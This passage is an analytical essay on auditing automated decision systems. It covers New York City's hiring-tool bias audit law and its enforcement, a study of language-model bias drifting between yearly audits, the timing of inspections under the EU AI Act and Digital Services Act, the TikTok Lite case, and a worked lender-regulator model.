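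Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits conducted under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list the choice of metrics, the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the problems other cities should avoid. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in more demanding rules, but anyone can verify these gaps by reading the rule.

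### Combining several employers' data

An auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps small employers, whose own decisions may be too few for a meaningful ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, which obscures the differences between jobs and even between employers.

In an example with invented figures, two employers use the same tool, and one interviews a much larger share of its applicants.

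| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Combined | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

Women do worse than men at both employers, and both ratios are below 0.8. The combined ratio is 0.92 because more of the women applied to the employer that was easier to get into. Either employer could rely on the combined audit and publish the 0.92. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends calculating ratios for each position, which US employment standards already consider. A small employer would again have too few decisions for this, so the auditor might have to publish both figures.

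Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the draft rule, said the law makes employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". A combined figure shows this for the tool's users as a whole, but a candidate applying to Employer A learns little from it about her own chances.

### Before use, and every year after that

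An employer needs an audit before it first uses a tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) describes the requirement as an audit "within a year prior to its use". That first audit is ex ante for the employer, but other employers may already have been screening candidates with the tool for years.

The rule generally requires an audit to use historical data, which are records of the tool's past use on real candidates. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data. Once it has used the tool, it may rely on such an audit only if it has given its own data to the auditor, according to the National Law Review. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The summary must then include the reason and a description of where the test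 data came from.

| Situation | Usual evidence | Timing for the employer | Timing for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No employer has used the tool | Test data | Ex ante | Ex ante |
| The tool is in use elsewhere but new to this employer | Other employers' records | Ex ante | Ex post |
| The employer renews its audit after a year | Historical records, including any the employer holds | Ex post | Ex post |

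The law does not provide for an in media res audit. An employer that wants to test a covered tool on real candidates in one office needs the audit before the trial begins, when it has no decisions of its own for the auditor to examine. The law does not require another audit when the trial ends.

An ex ante audit does not give the auditor much influence over development either, because the vendor has usually finished building the tool by the time an employer is ready to use it. The audit can stop the employer from buying the tool, but the law does not place anyone at the vendor while it chooses its training data.

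The evidence can also be old. If an auditor reports in January 2026 on decisions made during 2025, the employer can rely on her report until January 2027, when some of those decisions will be two years old. Neither the law nor the rule explicitly requires an earlier audit when the tool changes. A heavily revised tool is arguably a new tool that needs its own audit, but the employer would have to notice the revision and decide that for itself.

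### Few employers have published audits

The best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024) by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5% in each case.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have concluded that their tools were not covered. An outsider who finds no report can't tell which explanation is right. Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not apply to them, or not published their audits.

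Employers can defend not publishing an audit. If recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor among several, the final rule exempts the tool from the law. Publishing voluntarily would also be risky, since a low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and reported that most companies considered their tools exempt. They blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of covered tools, and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

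The definition is therefore a more serious weakness than the calculation. An employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and it can change the answer by revising how much weight its written policy gives to the score. To check whether recruiters follow the policy, an inspector would have to observe how they make decisions, which a job applicant or a student with a web browser can't do.

### The state audits the city's enforcement

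In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that found DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit's main criticisms, as listed in Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, were that DCWP handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records, did little to look for violations on its own initiative and reviewed employers' bias audits inadequately.

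*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance website, reports that DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, though one company could account for more than one of them. Because the companies were the same, the difference must come from how the two groups reviewed them.

In June 2025, before the audit appeared, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The council had passed the law in Bill de Blasio's last month as mayor, and his administration had provided no new resources to make up for the agency's lack of expertise. When DCWP began writing the rules, the bias audit was a new and undefined concept. The agency consulted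 the city's technology office, held hearings and met with auditors, businesses and civil rights advocates. Mayuga said DCWP took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

The lack of resources is a fair defence, since the council gave a consumer-protection agency a technical job without funding it. The small number of complaints is a much weaker defence. A rejected candidate sees neither her score nor anyone else's, so she has little reason to suspect that the tool is biased. If the employer never tells her about the tool, she may not know there is anything to complain about. If DCWP handled complaints inconsistently, as the Comptroller found, its count of them also did not reliably measure compliance.

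DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner at the start of 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the city has given DCWP more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division will help it with complex, data-driven investigations. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

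These changes address part of Mayuga's explanation, because DCWP now has more people who could check an employer's claim to be exempt. But more staff and a tougher commissioner do not guarantee penalties under Local Law 144, and much of Levine's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions.

The council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which became law in January without the mayor's signature. It requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. It does not change which tools need a bias audit or what the auditor must calculate.

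### How long does an audit result last?

A hiring tool can change between its yearly audits, and better enforcement would not solve that problem. Such changes are most likely when an employer or vendor builds the tool on a language model that another company runs and updates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how well audit results for such models stay valid over time, and used New York's one-year limit as an example of the assumption that they do.

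The test was about venture capital, not hiring. Each model received a startup's pitch, initially for an AI language-learning tool, with a short profile of the founder, and was asked whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names suggested two genders and six origins, such as French, Han Chinese or Roma. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model for one pitch.

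Facchini ran the test in three rounds over 13 months, sending a total of 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The rounds covered four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again five weeks later, this time with six different pitches.

By the second round, only one of the original four was still available in the same way.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it |
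|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, but due to shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Retired on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the hosting service that Facchini had used |

This is the study's strongest evidence because it does not depend on any statistical test. An organisation that had built a tool on one of the other three models in September 2025 would have had to change the model, or how it accessed the model, less than a year after its audit.

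### What happened to the bias

All the models favoured founders from elite universities. GPT-4.1 gave them about €17,000 more on average in September 2025 and about €13,000 more a year later. Facchini divides this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts vary. The result fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year and was 0.38 five weeks later.

The premium may not have fallen. The drop is statistically significant if each of the model's 5,400 answers counts as separate evidence. But the answers concern only 36 names, and the model may treat one French name differently from another. In a stricter test that allows for this, the drop could easily be due to chance. So could every other individual change, including the loss of an advantage for founders with French names. Only the nine effects taken together differed significantly between the two years.

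Newer models still favored founders from elite universities, but in a different way. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

New York's required ratios would not show this preference, because they cover only sex and race or ethnicity. If a similar bias concerned men and women, the ratios would show a wider gap in how often the tool selected each group. But the ratios would improve if a tool began selecting men and women equally often, even while recommending lower starting salaries for the women.

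The preference for elite founders appeared in all 16 tests that used the original pitch. In the last round, which tested six models on six pitches, it was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2025 audit that found this preference in language models would still have been right in late 2026, but its estimate of the preference's size would not have been a reliable guide, because the size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 tests.

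### Short notice from the companies that run the models

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the policies, contracts and technical documents of the five developers and the hosting service. The notice they promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could check the promise, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

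Some model changes are easy to miss. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the ​change in its changelog, but the model's answers contained no notice of it. An employer whose software still requested 3.7 would have received decisions from a model its auditor had never tested.

### Tying new audits to changes in the model

Facchini proposes a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed date. Developers would have to announce changes, and every answer would have to be labeled with the model version that produced it. Employers would keep those records and the exact instructions they gave the model, so that an auditor could tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan for frontier models, an audit's conclusions would likewise lapse when the facts behind them change.

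Facchini also suggests auditing successive models from the same developer as a class. The results suggest that an employer could learn from such an audit which biases to look for, but not whether its current tool's impact ratio is above or below 0.8.

The study has several limits. Facchini did not test any hiring tool or use real applicants. Degrees from elite universities are not a protected characteristic, favouring them may make economic sense, and Facchini does not call it unfair. In 2025 the test software did not record which model had actually answered, so the study can't show why GPT-4.1's answers changed. Facchini tested the successors to the other three original models a year later, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a new model from that of time. Facchini repeated each test only once, and Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks without any known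 change to the model. Facchini worked out the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds.

It is unclear how many audits under Local Law 144 go out of date before the year is up. A vendor that trains its own scoring model, or runs a downloaded one on its own computers, decides when that model changes and can tell its auditor. The risk is greatest for tools built on language models that another company runs.

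Tying audits to changes would also alter the kind of evidence that New York's auditors use. A new version would have no past decisions to examine, so the auditor would have to run it on test data or on saved applications from earlier candidates and compare its choices with the old version's. That audit would be ex ante for the new version, even at an employer that had used the tool for years. It would also have to be quick. Three months' notice might be enough, but an employer that learned of a change on the day it happened would have to stop using the tool or use an unaudited version.

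## European Union law and the choice of when to inspect

New York's hiring law requires an audit before an employer uses a tool, but the city may not find out until much later whether the employer had one. Gillis and colleagues distinguish "rule timing", the stage of a system's life that a rule governs, from "scrutiny timing", the stage at which somebody checks whether the developer followed the rule. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act set many rules for the time before release but leave much of the outside checking until afterwards.

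### Rules for one stage, checks at another

A regulator that forbids lenders to use religion as an input to a loan model can check compliance before training, by making lenders apply for a licence, or wait until the model is finished or in use. Rules about later stages leave fewer choices of when to check, because the regulator can't test a model before it is built or count loans before they are made.

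| Rule | Check before training | Check after training, before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must not use religion | Review the planned inputs | Inspect the finished model's inputs | Inspect them after a complaint |
| The model must cope with a simulated recession | Impossible | Run the simulation | Run it on a saved copy of the model |
| The gap in approvals must stay below a limit | Impossible | Impossible | Count the approvals |

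A regulator that inspects late can wait for signs of trouble and examine only the lenders that show them. US discrimination law often works this way. A disparate-impact case starts from a gap between groups that appears after release, but whether the company had a business reason for its design depends on what happened during development.

Gillis and colleagues also distinguish mandates, which prescribe what a firm must do, from evaluation obligations, which require it to go through a process such as identifying risks. An auditor can often check whether a model meets a mandate by inspecting the model itself, but she needs a lender's records to check that it considered the risks properly.

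### What the AI Act requires before a sale

Under the AI Act, the loan model would count as high-risk because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. Annex III of the Act also lists hiring software and systems that decide who qualifies for welfare. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 10 sets quality standards for the training and test data and requires the provider to look for biases and correct them. Neither article sets a minimum impact ratio, so a lender could comply with both and still approve women less often than men.

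The Act also bans some systems. Gillis and colleagues class these bans as rules that apply before training, but the newest ones don't fit that description. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, bans the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the regulation, developers may still build the technical capability, so the ban applies at release.

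Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. *Article 43*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two routes. In the first, internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, its technical documentation and whether development matched that documentation. The second involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments.

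Lenders, hiring-software companies and welfare agencies all use internal control. Of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. Gillis and colleagues accurately describe conformity assessment as a check before deployment, but for most of these systems only the provider does the checking. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, which sets out internal control, doesn't require the checkers to be separate from the engineers. A lender could therefore complete the procedure without an audit in the sense used here.

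A notified body can inspect much more than most outsiders can. It can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and to the model's parameters if other ways of checking are not enough. The provider usually chooses and pays the body, which makes it an internal auditor under the contract-based definition. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, so EU law provides for a government audit before deployment.

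The Act lets providers decide that their system needs no assessment because it poses no significant risk, even though it belongs to a listed category. They must document their reasons before the sale and register the system, and an EU authority can ask to see their reasoning. New York employers can also decide that the city's hiring law doesn't apply to them, but they don't have to register that decision.

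The Act also ties new assessments to changes in the system, as Facchini recommends for hiring tools, by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. However, a system that keeps learning after release does not need one for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. For example, a lender could declare in advance that its model will update its estimates every month, and those updates would not need a new assessment.

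### Trials under supervision

The AI Act also allows audits in media res. In a "regulatory sandbox", a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority, and the plan may include tests on real people. Every member state must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027.

Providers can also run real-world trials outside a sandbox. According to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they generally need an authority's approval, but if the authority does not reply within 30 days, the trial counts as approved where national law allows this. Trials can last up to six months and may be extended by another six. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

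These conditions address one objection to Amsterdam's trial, that a mistaken flag could lead to a real investigation. A city can disregard a model's score but can't undo a home visit, so an authority that approved such a trial would need to ensure that someone checked each flag before investigators acted on it.

### Monitoring by the provider, inspection by the state

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This duty comes from Article 72, as the European Commission's *Article 72* confirms, although Gillis and colleagues attribute it to Article 79. The difference matters because the provider monitors itself under Article 72, whereas Article 79 is about public authorities, as Gillis and colleagues correctly state elsewhere in their chapter.

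The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system poses a risk. The evaluation takes place after the system is on the market, but it covers all the Act's requirements, including those for development. If the system fails, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

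Authorities can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation, training data and test data where they need it. They can demand the source code only if it is necessary and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, so an inspector in year five should find a description of the training data and the main design choices. The ten-year rule doesn't cover the data themselves, so the inspector might be unable to recompute the weights of a reweighted dataset.

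Article 4a could make that problem worse. It lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to find and correct bias when other data isn't enough. They must prevent other parties from accessing the sensitive data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After a lender deleted the data, it would still have a record of why it needed the data, but an outside auditor could no longer recalculate the approval rates by ethnicity.

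The rule protects applicants from leaks and misuse, but it removes some of the best evidence about a fairness mitigation. A lender could preserve some of that evidence by running the auditor's tests before deleting the data and keeping the counts for each group, as Amsterdam's staff did when they ran the journalists' tests. Someone would have to plan the later audit while the bias correction is still under way.

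The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, demand explanations from staff, appoint independent auditors and order a company to retain data and documents. A retention order can preserve evidence for a later audit unless the company has already deleted it.

The AI Office is also responsible for assessing the systems in its remit that need an outside check before sale. It must delegate this work to notified bodies. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, but the provider they audit pays them directly, so the distinction between internal and external auditors doesn't describe them well.

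### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the Act's checks on hiring, lending and welfare systems are not yet in force. The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
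| Most other rules, and enforcement of those in force | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the definition of high-risk systems and the requirements for them, but not the articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and market surveillance. A lender therefore currently has no requirements to verify in a conformity assessment. Authorities can already use Article 79 against a banned system, but not against a lender for poor training data.

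A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline stays exempt afterwards unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment. The company might avoid a redesign that would make the tool fairer, because the redesign could make all the duties apply. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

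The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. A provider of biometric software can choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant standards. Without them, it needs an assessment by a notified body, so publishing the standards could reduce the number of outside assessments.

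Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would have preferred deeper changes. The delay does have a real effect on auditors, though, because for at least another year the Act does not require lenders or hiring-software companies to produce the evidence described above.

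### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers the whole service, including the algorithms, and has three main instruments for examining them.

| Instrument | Who does the work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The platform | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks |
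| Audit | A firm that the platform hires and pays | Every year |
| Data access | Researchers approved by a national regulator | On request, for data the platform holds |

Risk assessments cover dangers such as harm to children, threats to elections and the spread of illegal content. A video platform that wanted to replace its recommendation algorithm might have to assess the new version first and send the Commission a report. It would not have to wait for permission, so the duty is weaker than the FDA's approval requirement for drugs.

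The yearly audit checks whether the platform met its obligations, including the duty to assess risks. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform can remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission receives the full version. People who read METR's work on Anthropic have no such regulator to review the redacted evidence for them.

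Researchers who want non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. They have no contract to audit the platform, so they are the external auditors in this system. They can study effects that a compliance audit might miss, such as whether teenagers who see more videos about dieting later search for more of them. But they mostly see a feature after it has reached the public.

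The Digital Services Act and the AI Act overlap when a platform contains an AI system, such as a chatbot inside a search engine. The European Union calls the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, but the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore receive an auditor's finding about the chatbot but be unable to use it under the AI Act without the company's consent.

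### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially among children.

TikTok had not given the Commission a risk assessment for the launch of TikTok Lite Rewards. According to EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), a Commission statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute that would circumvent the withdrawal,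 and the Commission made these promises binding on 5 August.

The proceedings took 105 days and were the first the Commission closed under the Digital Services Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said the programme "could have had very addictive consequences". TikTok told Euronews (2024) it was pleased with the "amicable resolution".

The rule applied before launch, but the Commission enforced it after the programme had launched in two countries. It could act quickly because a missing report is easy to detect. To prove that the rewards were addictive, it would have needed data on users' behaviour, and collecting them would have meant leaving the programme running.

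The sources differ on what the Commission established. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024) says that TikTok had failed both to perform the assessment and to submit it. The Commission's statement presents only the failure to provide a report as fact, and the lack of a proper assessment as a concern. The case ended with commitments instead of a ruling, so it gave other platforms little guidance on how thorough an assessment has to be. The Commission would find it harder to stop a platform that files a superficial report on time.

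The rewards programme was a points scheme and not an AI model, but the same duty covers changes to recommendation algorithms. TikTok introduced and suspended the programme within a month, so a yearly audit would have come too late to influence the launch.

The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, after the TikTok Lite case had ended. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. Outsiders could observe these faults without inspecting an algorithm. The two cases show that the Commission can enforce duties whose breach is visible, such as filing a report or giving researchers access to data, but they provide no evidence that it can tell a good risk assessment from a poor one.

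### A lender, a regulator and an uncertain economy

Gillis and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to ask when a regulator should inspect. A lender chooses a risky policy of lending to many people, a conservative policy of lending only to very safe borrowers, or an imprecise policy that adds random errors that benefit nobody. The economy then turns out good or bad. The figures show the lender's profit and the regulator's utility, a score for how much the regulator likes the result.

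| Policy | Profit, good economy | Profit, bad economy | Utility, good economy | Utility, bad economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before choosing, the lender sees training data that contain a hint about the economy. A quarter of the time the data are pessimistic, and the economy will certainly be bad. Otherwise the data are optimistic, and the economy has a two-thirds chance of being good.

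With optimistic data, both sides prefer the risky policy. The regulator's expected utility is 5 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 3 from the risky policy and 2 from the conservative one. With pessimistic data, they disagree. The lender earns 2 from the risky policy and 1 from the conservative one, while the regulator's utility is −1 from the risky policy and 2 from the conservative one. The regulator therefore wants the lender to choose the conservative policy only when the data are pessimistic.

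Gillis and colleagues compare five ways of regulating the lender. Here *c* is the cost of examining the training data and the model.

| Approach | What the lender chooses | Regulator's utility | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before deployment | Risky only with optimistic data | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
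| Audit of the training stage only after a bad outcome | Risky only with optimistic data | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

With the heavy penalty, the lender's profit is −6 whenever it chooses the risky policy and the economy is bad. Even with optimistic data, the lender would expect only 6 × 2/3 − 6 × 1/3 = 2 from the risky policy, less than the 3 it expects from the conservative one. The penalty makes the lender cautious even when the regulator would like it to lend more.

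An audit before deployment can distinguish the two situations. The regulator gets 3 in the three-quarters of cases with optimistic data and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.75 before subtracting the audit's cost, *c*. The audit is better than no rule if *c* is below 0.75.

The last approach produces the same behaviour with fewer audits. The regulator inspects the training data only if the lender used the risky policy and the economy turned out bad, and punishes the lender only if the data were pessimistic. A lender that used the risky policy with pessimistic data would be certain to face an audit, so it doesn't. The regulator therefore investigates only when optimistic data are followed by a bad economy, which happens a quarter of the time. If *c* is 0.6, the regulator's utility is 2.6 with the later audit and 2.15 with the earlier one.

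### A milder penalty does the same job

The comparison favours audits less than it appears to, because the penalty in the table is harsher than necessary. Gillis and colleagues mention a milder penalty that reduces the lender's profit to zero after a bad outcome. Under this penalty, a lender with optimistic data expects 6 × 2/3 = 4 from the risky policy and 3 from the conservative one, so it chooses the risky policy. With pessimistic data, the risky policy earns nothing and the conservative one earns 1, so the lender chooses the conservative policy.

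This is the outcome the regulator wants. Its utility is 2.75 and it pays nothing for inspections, so in this example it should prefer the milder penalty to either audit. Any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 produces the same choices, so the regulator doesn't need to set the penalty precisely.

The lender does worse, with an expected profit of 3.25 instead of 3.75. A quarter of the time, it loses its profit because the economy turns bad, even though it made the choice the regulator wanted. If profit and utility count equally and nobody gains from the penalty, the lender and the regulator together get 6 with the penalty and 6.5 − *c*/4 with the later audit, so the audit is better overall if *c* is below 2. This supports using an audit to avoid punishing bad luck, but a regulator that cares only about its own utility would still choose the penalty.

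Gillis and colleagues reply that outcome-based penalties can fail when the future is less certain and the lender's liability is limited. In their example, a bad economy is certain when the data are pessimistic. If there were instead a 40% chance of a good economy, a lender facing the milder penalty would expect 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 from the risky policy and 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 from the conservative one. It would choose the risky policy, although the regulator's expected utility would be 1.4 from that policy and 2 from the conservative one.

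A slightly harsher penalty would solve this. If the lender's profit fell to −1 after a bad outcome, it would expect only 1.8 from the risky policy and choose the conservative one. But a lender with few assets may be unable to pay more than it earned. The objection is therefore strongest for small companies, and the AI Act worsens the problem by capping their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. The objection is weaker for a large platform, which can pay a fine far greater than the profit from one feature.

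Limited liability also weakens the cheap, later audit. If the worst penalty is zero profit and the regulator investigates only after bad outcomes, the lender again expects 2.4 from taking the risk, because it escapes the penalty whenever the economy does well. The regulator could examine the training stage every time the lender used the risky policy, even after good outcomes, but this would cost 0.75*c*, three times as much as before.

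An audit before deployment still works because the regulator can forbid the choice, but it adds little here. The regulator's utility is 2.6 with the free, milder penalty, so the audit does better only if *c* is below 0.15. The model gives a reason to inspect before deployment when penalties are weak and inspections are cheap, but uncertainty about the future is not enough by itself.

### What the lending model leaves out

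In this model the threat of punishment deters every lender, so a late audit never uncovers a harm that an early one would have prevented. But real lenders make mistakes, ignore rules or expect not to get caught. A penalty then comes after borrowers have taken on debts they can't repay, and it may not compensate them.

Severe harm doesn't automatically favour an early audit either. If the regulator's utility from the risky policy in a bad economy were below −4 instead of −1, it would prefer the conservative policy even with optimistic data, and a ban could secure that without an audit. Early inspection is most useful when a system is dangerous in some circumstances and valuable in others, and an inspector can tell those circumstances apart.

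The late audit also depends on records. To learn whether the lender ignored a warning, the regulator has to see the training data as they were when the lender made its choice. If the lender didn't save them, the regulator can either punish every bad outcome, including those caused by bad luck, or punish none. It could treat the failure to keep records as a breach itself, which would give lenders a reason to keep them. The AI Act's documentation duties will help once they apply, but Article 4a may require the lender to delete part of the evidence.

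Even with complete records, a regulator may not understand a complex system and may have to rely on a simplified description. Gillis and colleagues show that which details the description omits can matter more than how many. Suppose a lending policy could be risky, conservative or imprecise. If the description only separates the imprecise policy from the other two, the audit is useless because the regulator can't tell risky lending from conservative lending. A description that separates the risky policy from the other two gives the regulator all the information it needs. An explanation tool for auditors should therefore reveal the feature that the company and the regulator are likely to disagree about.

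The model also includes no limited trial between training and full deployment. Amsterdam learned the most about its welfare model during such a trial, and a regulator that could only inspect before release or wait for harm in wide use would have missed it.
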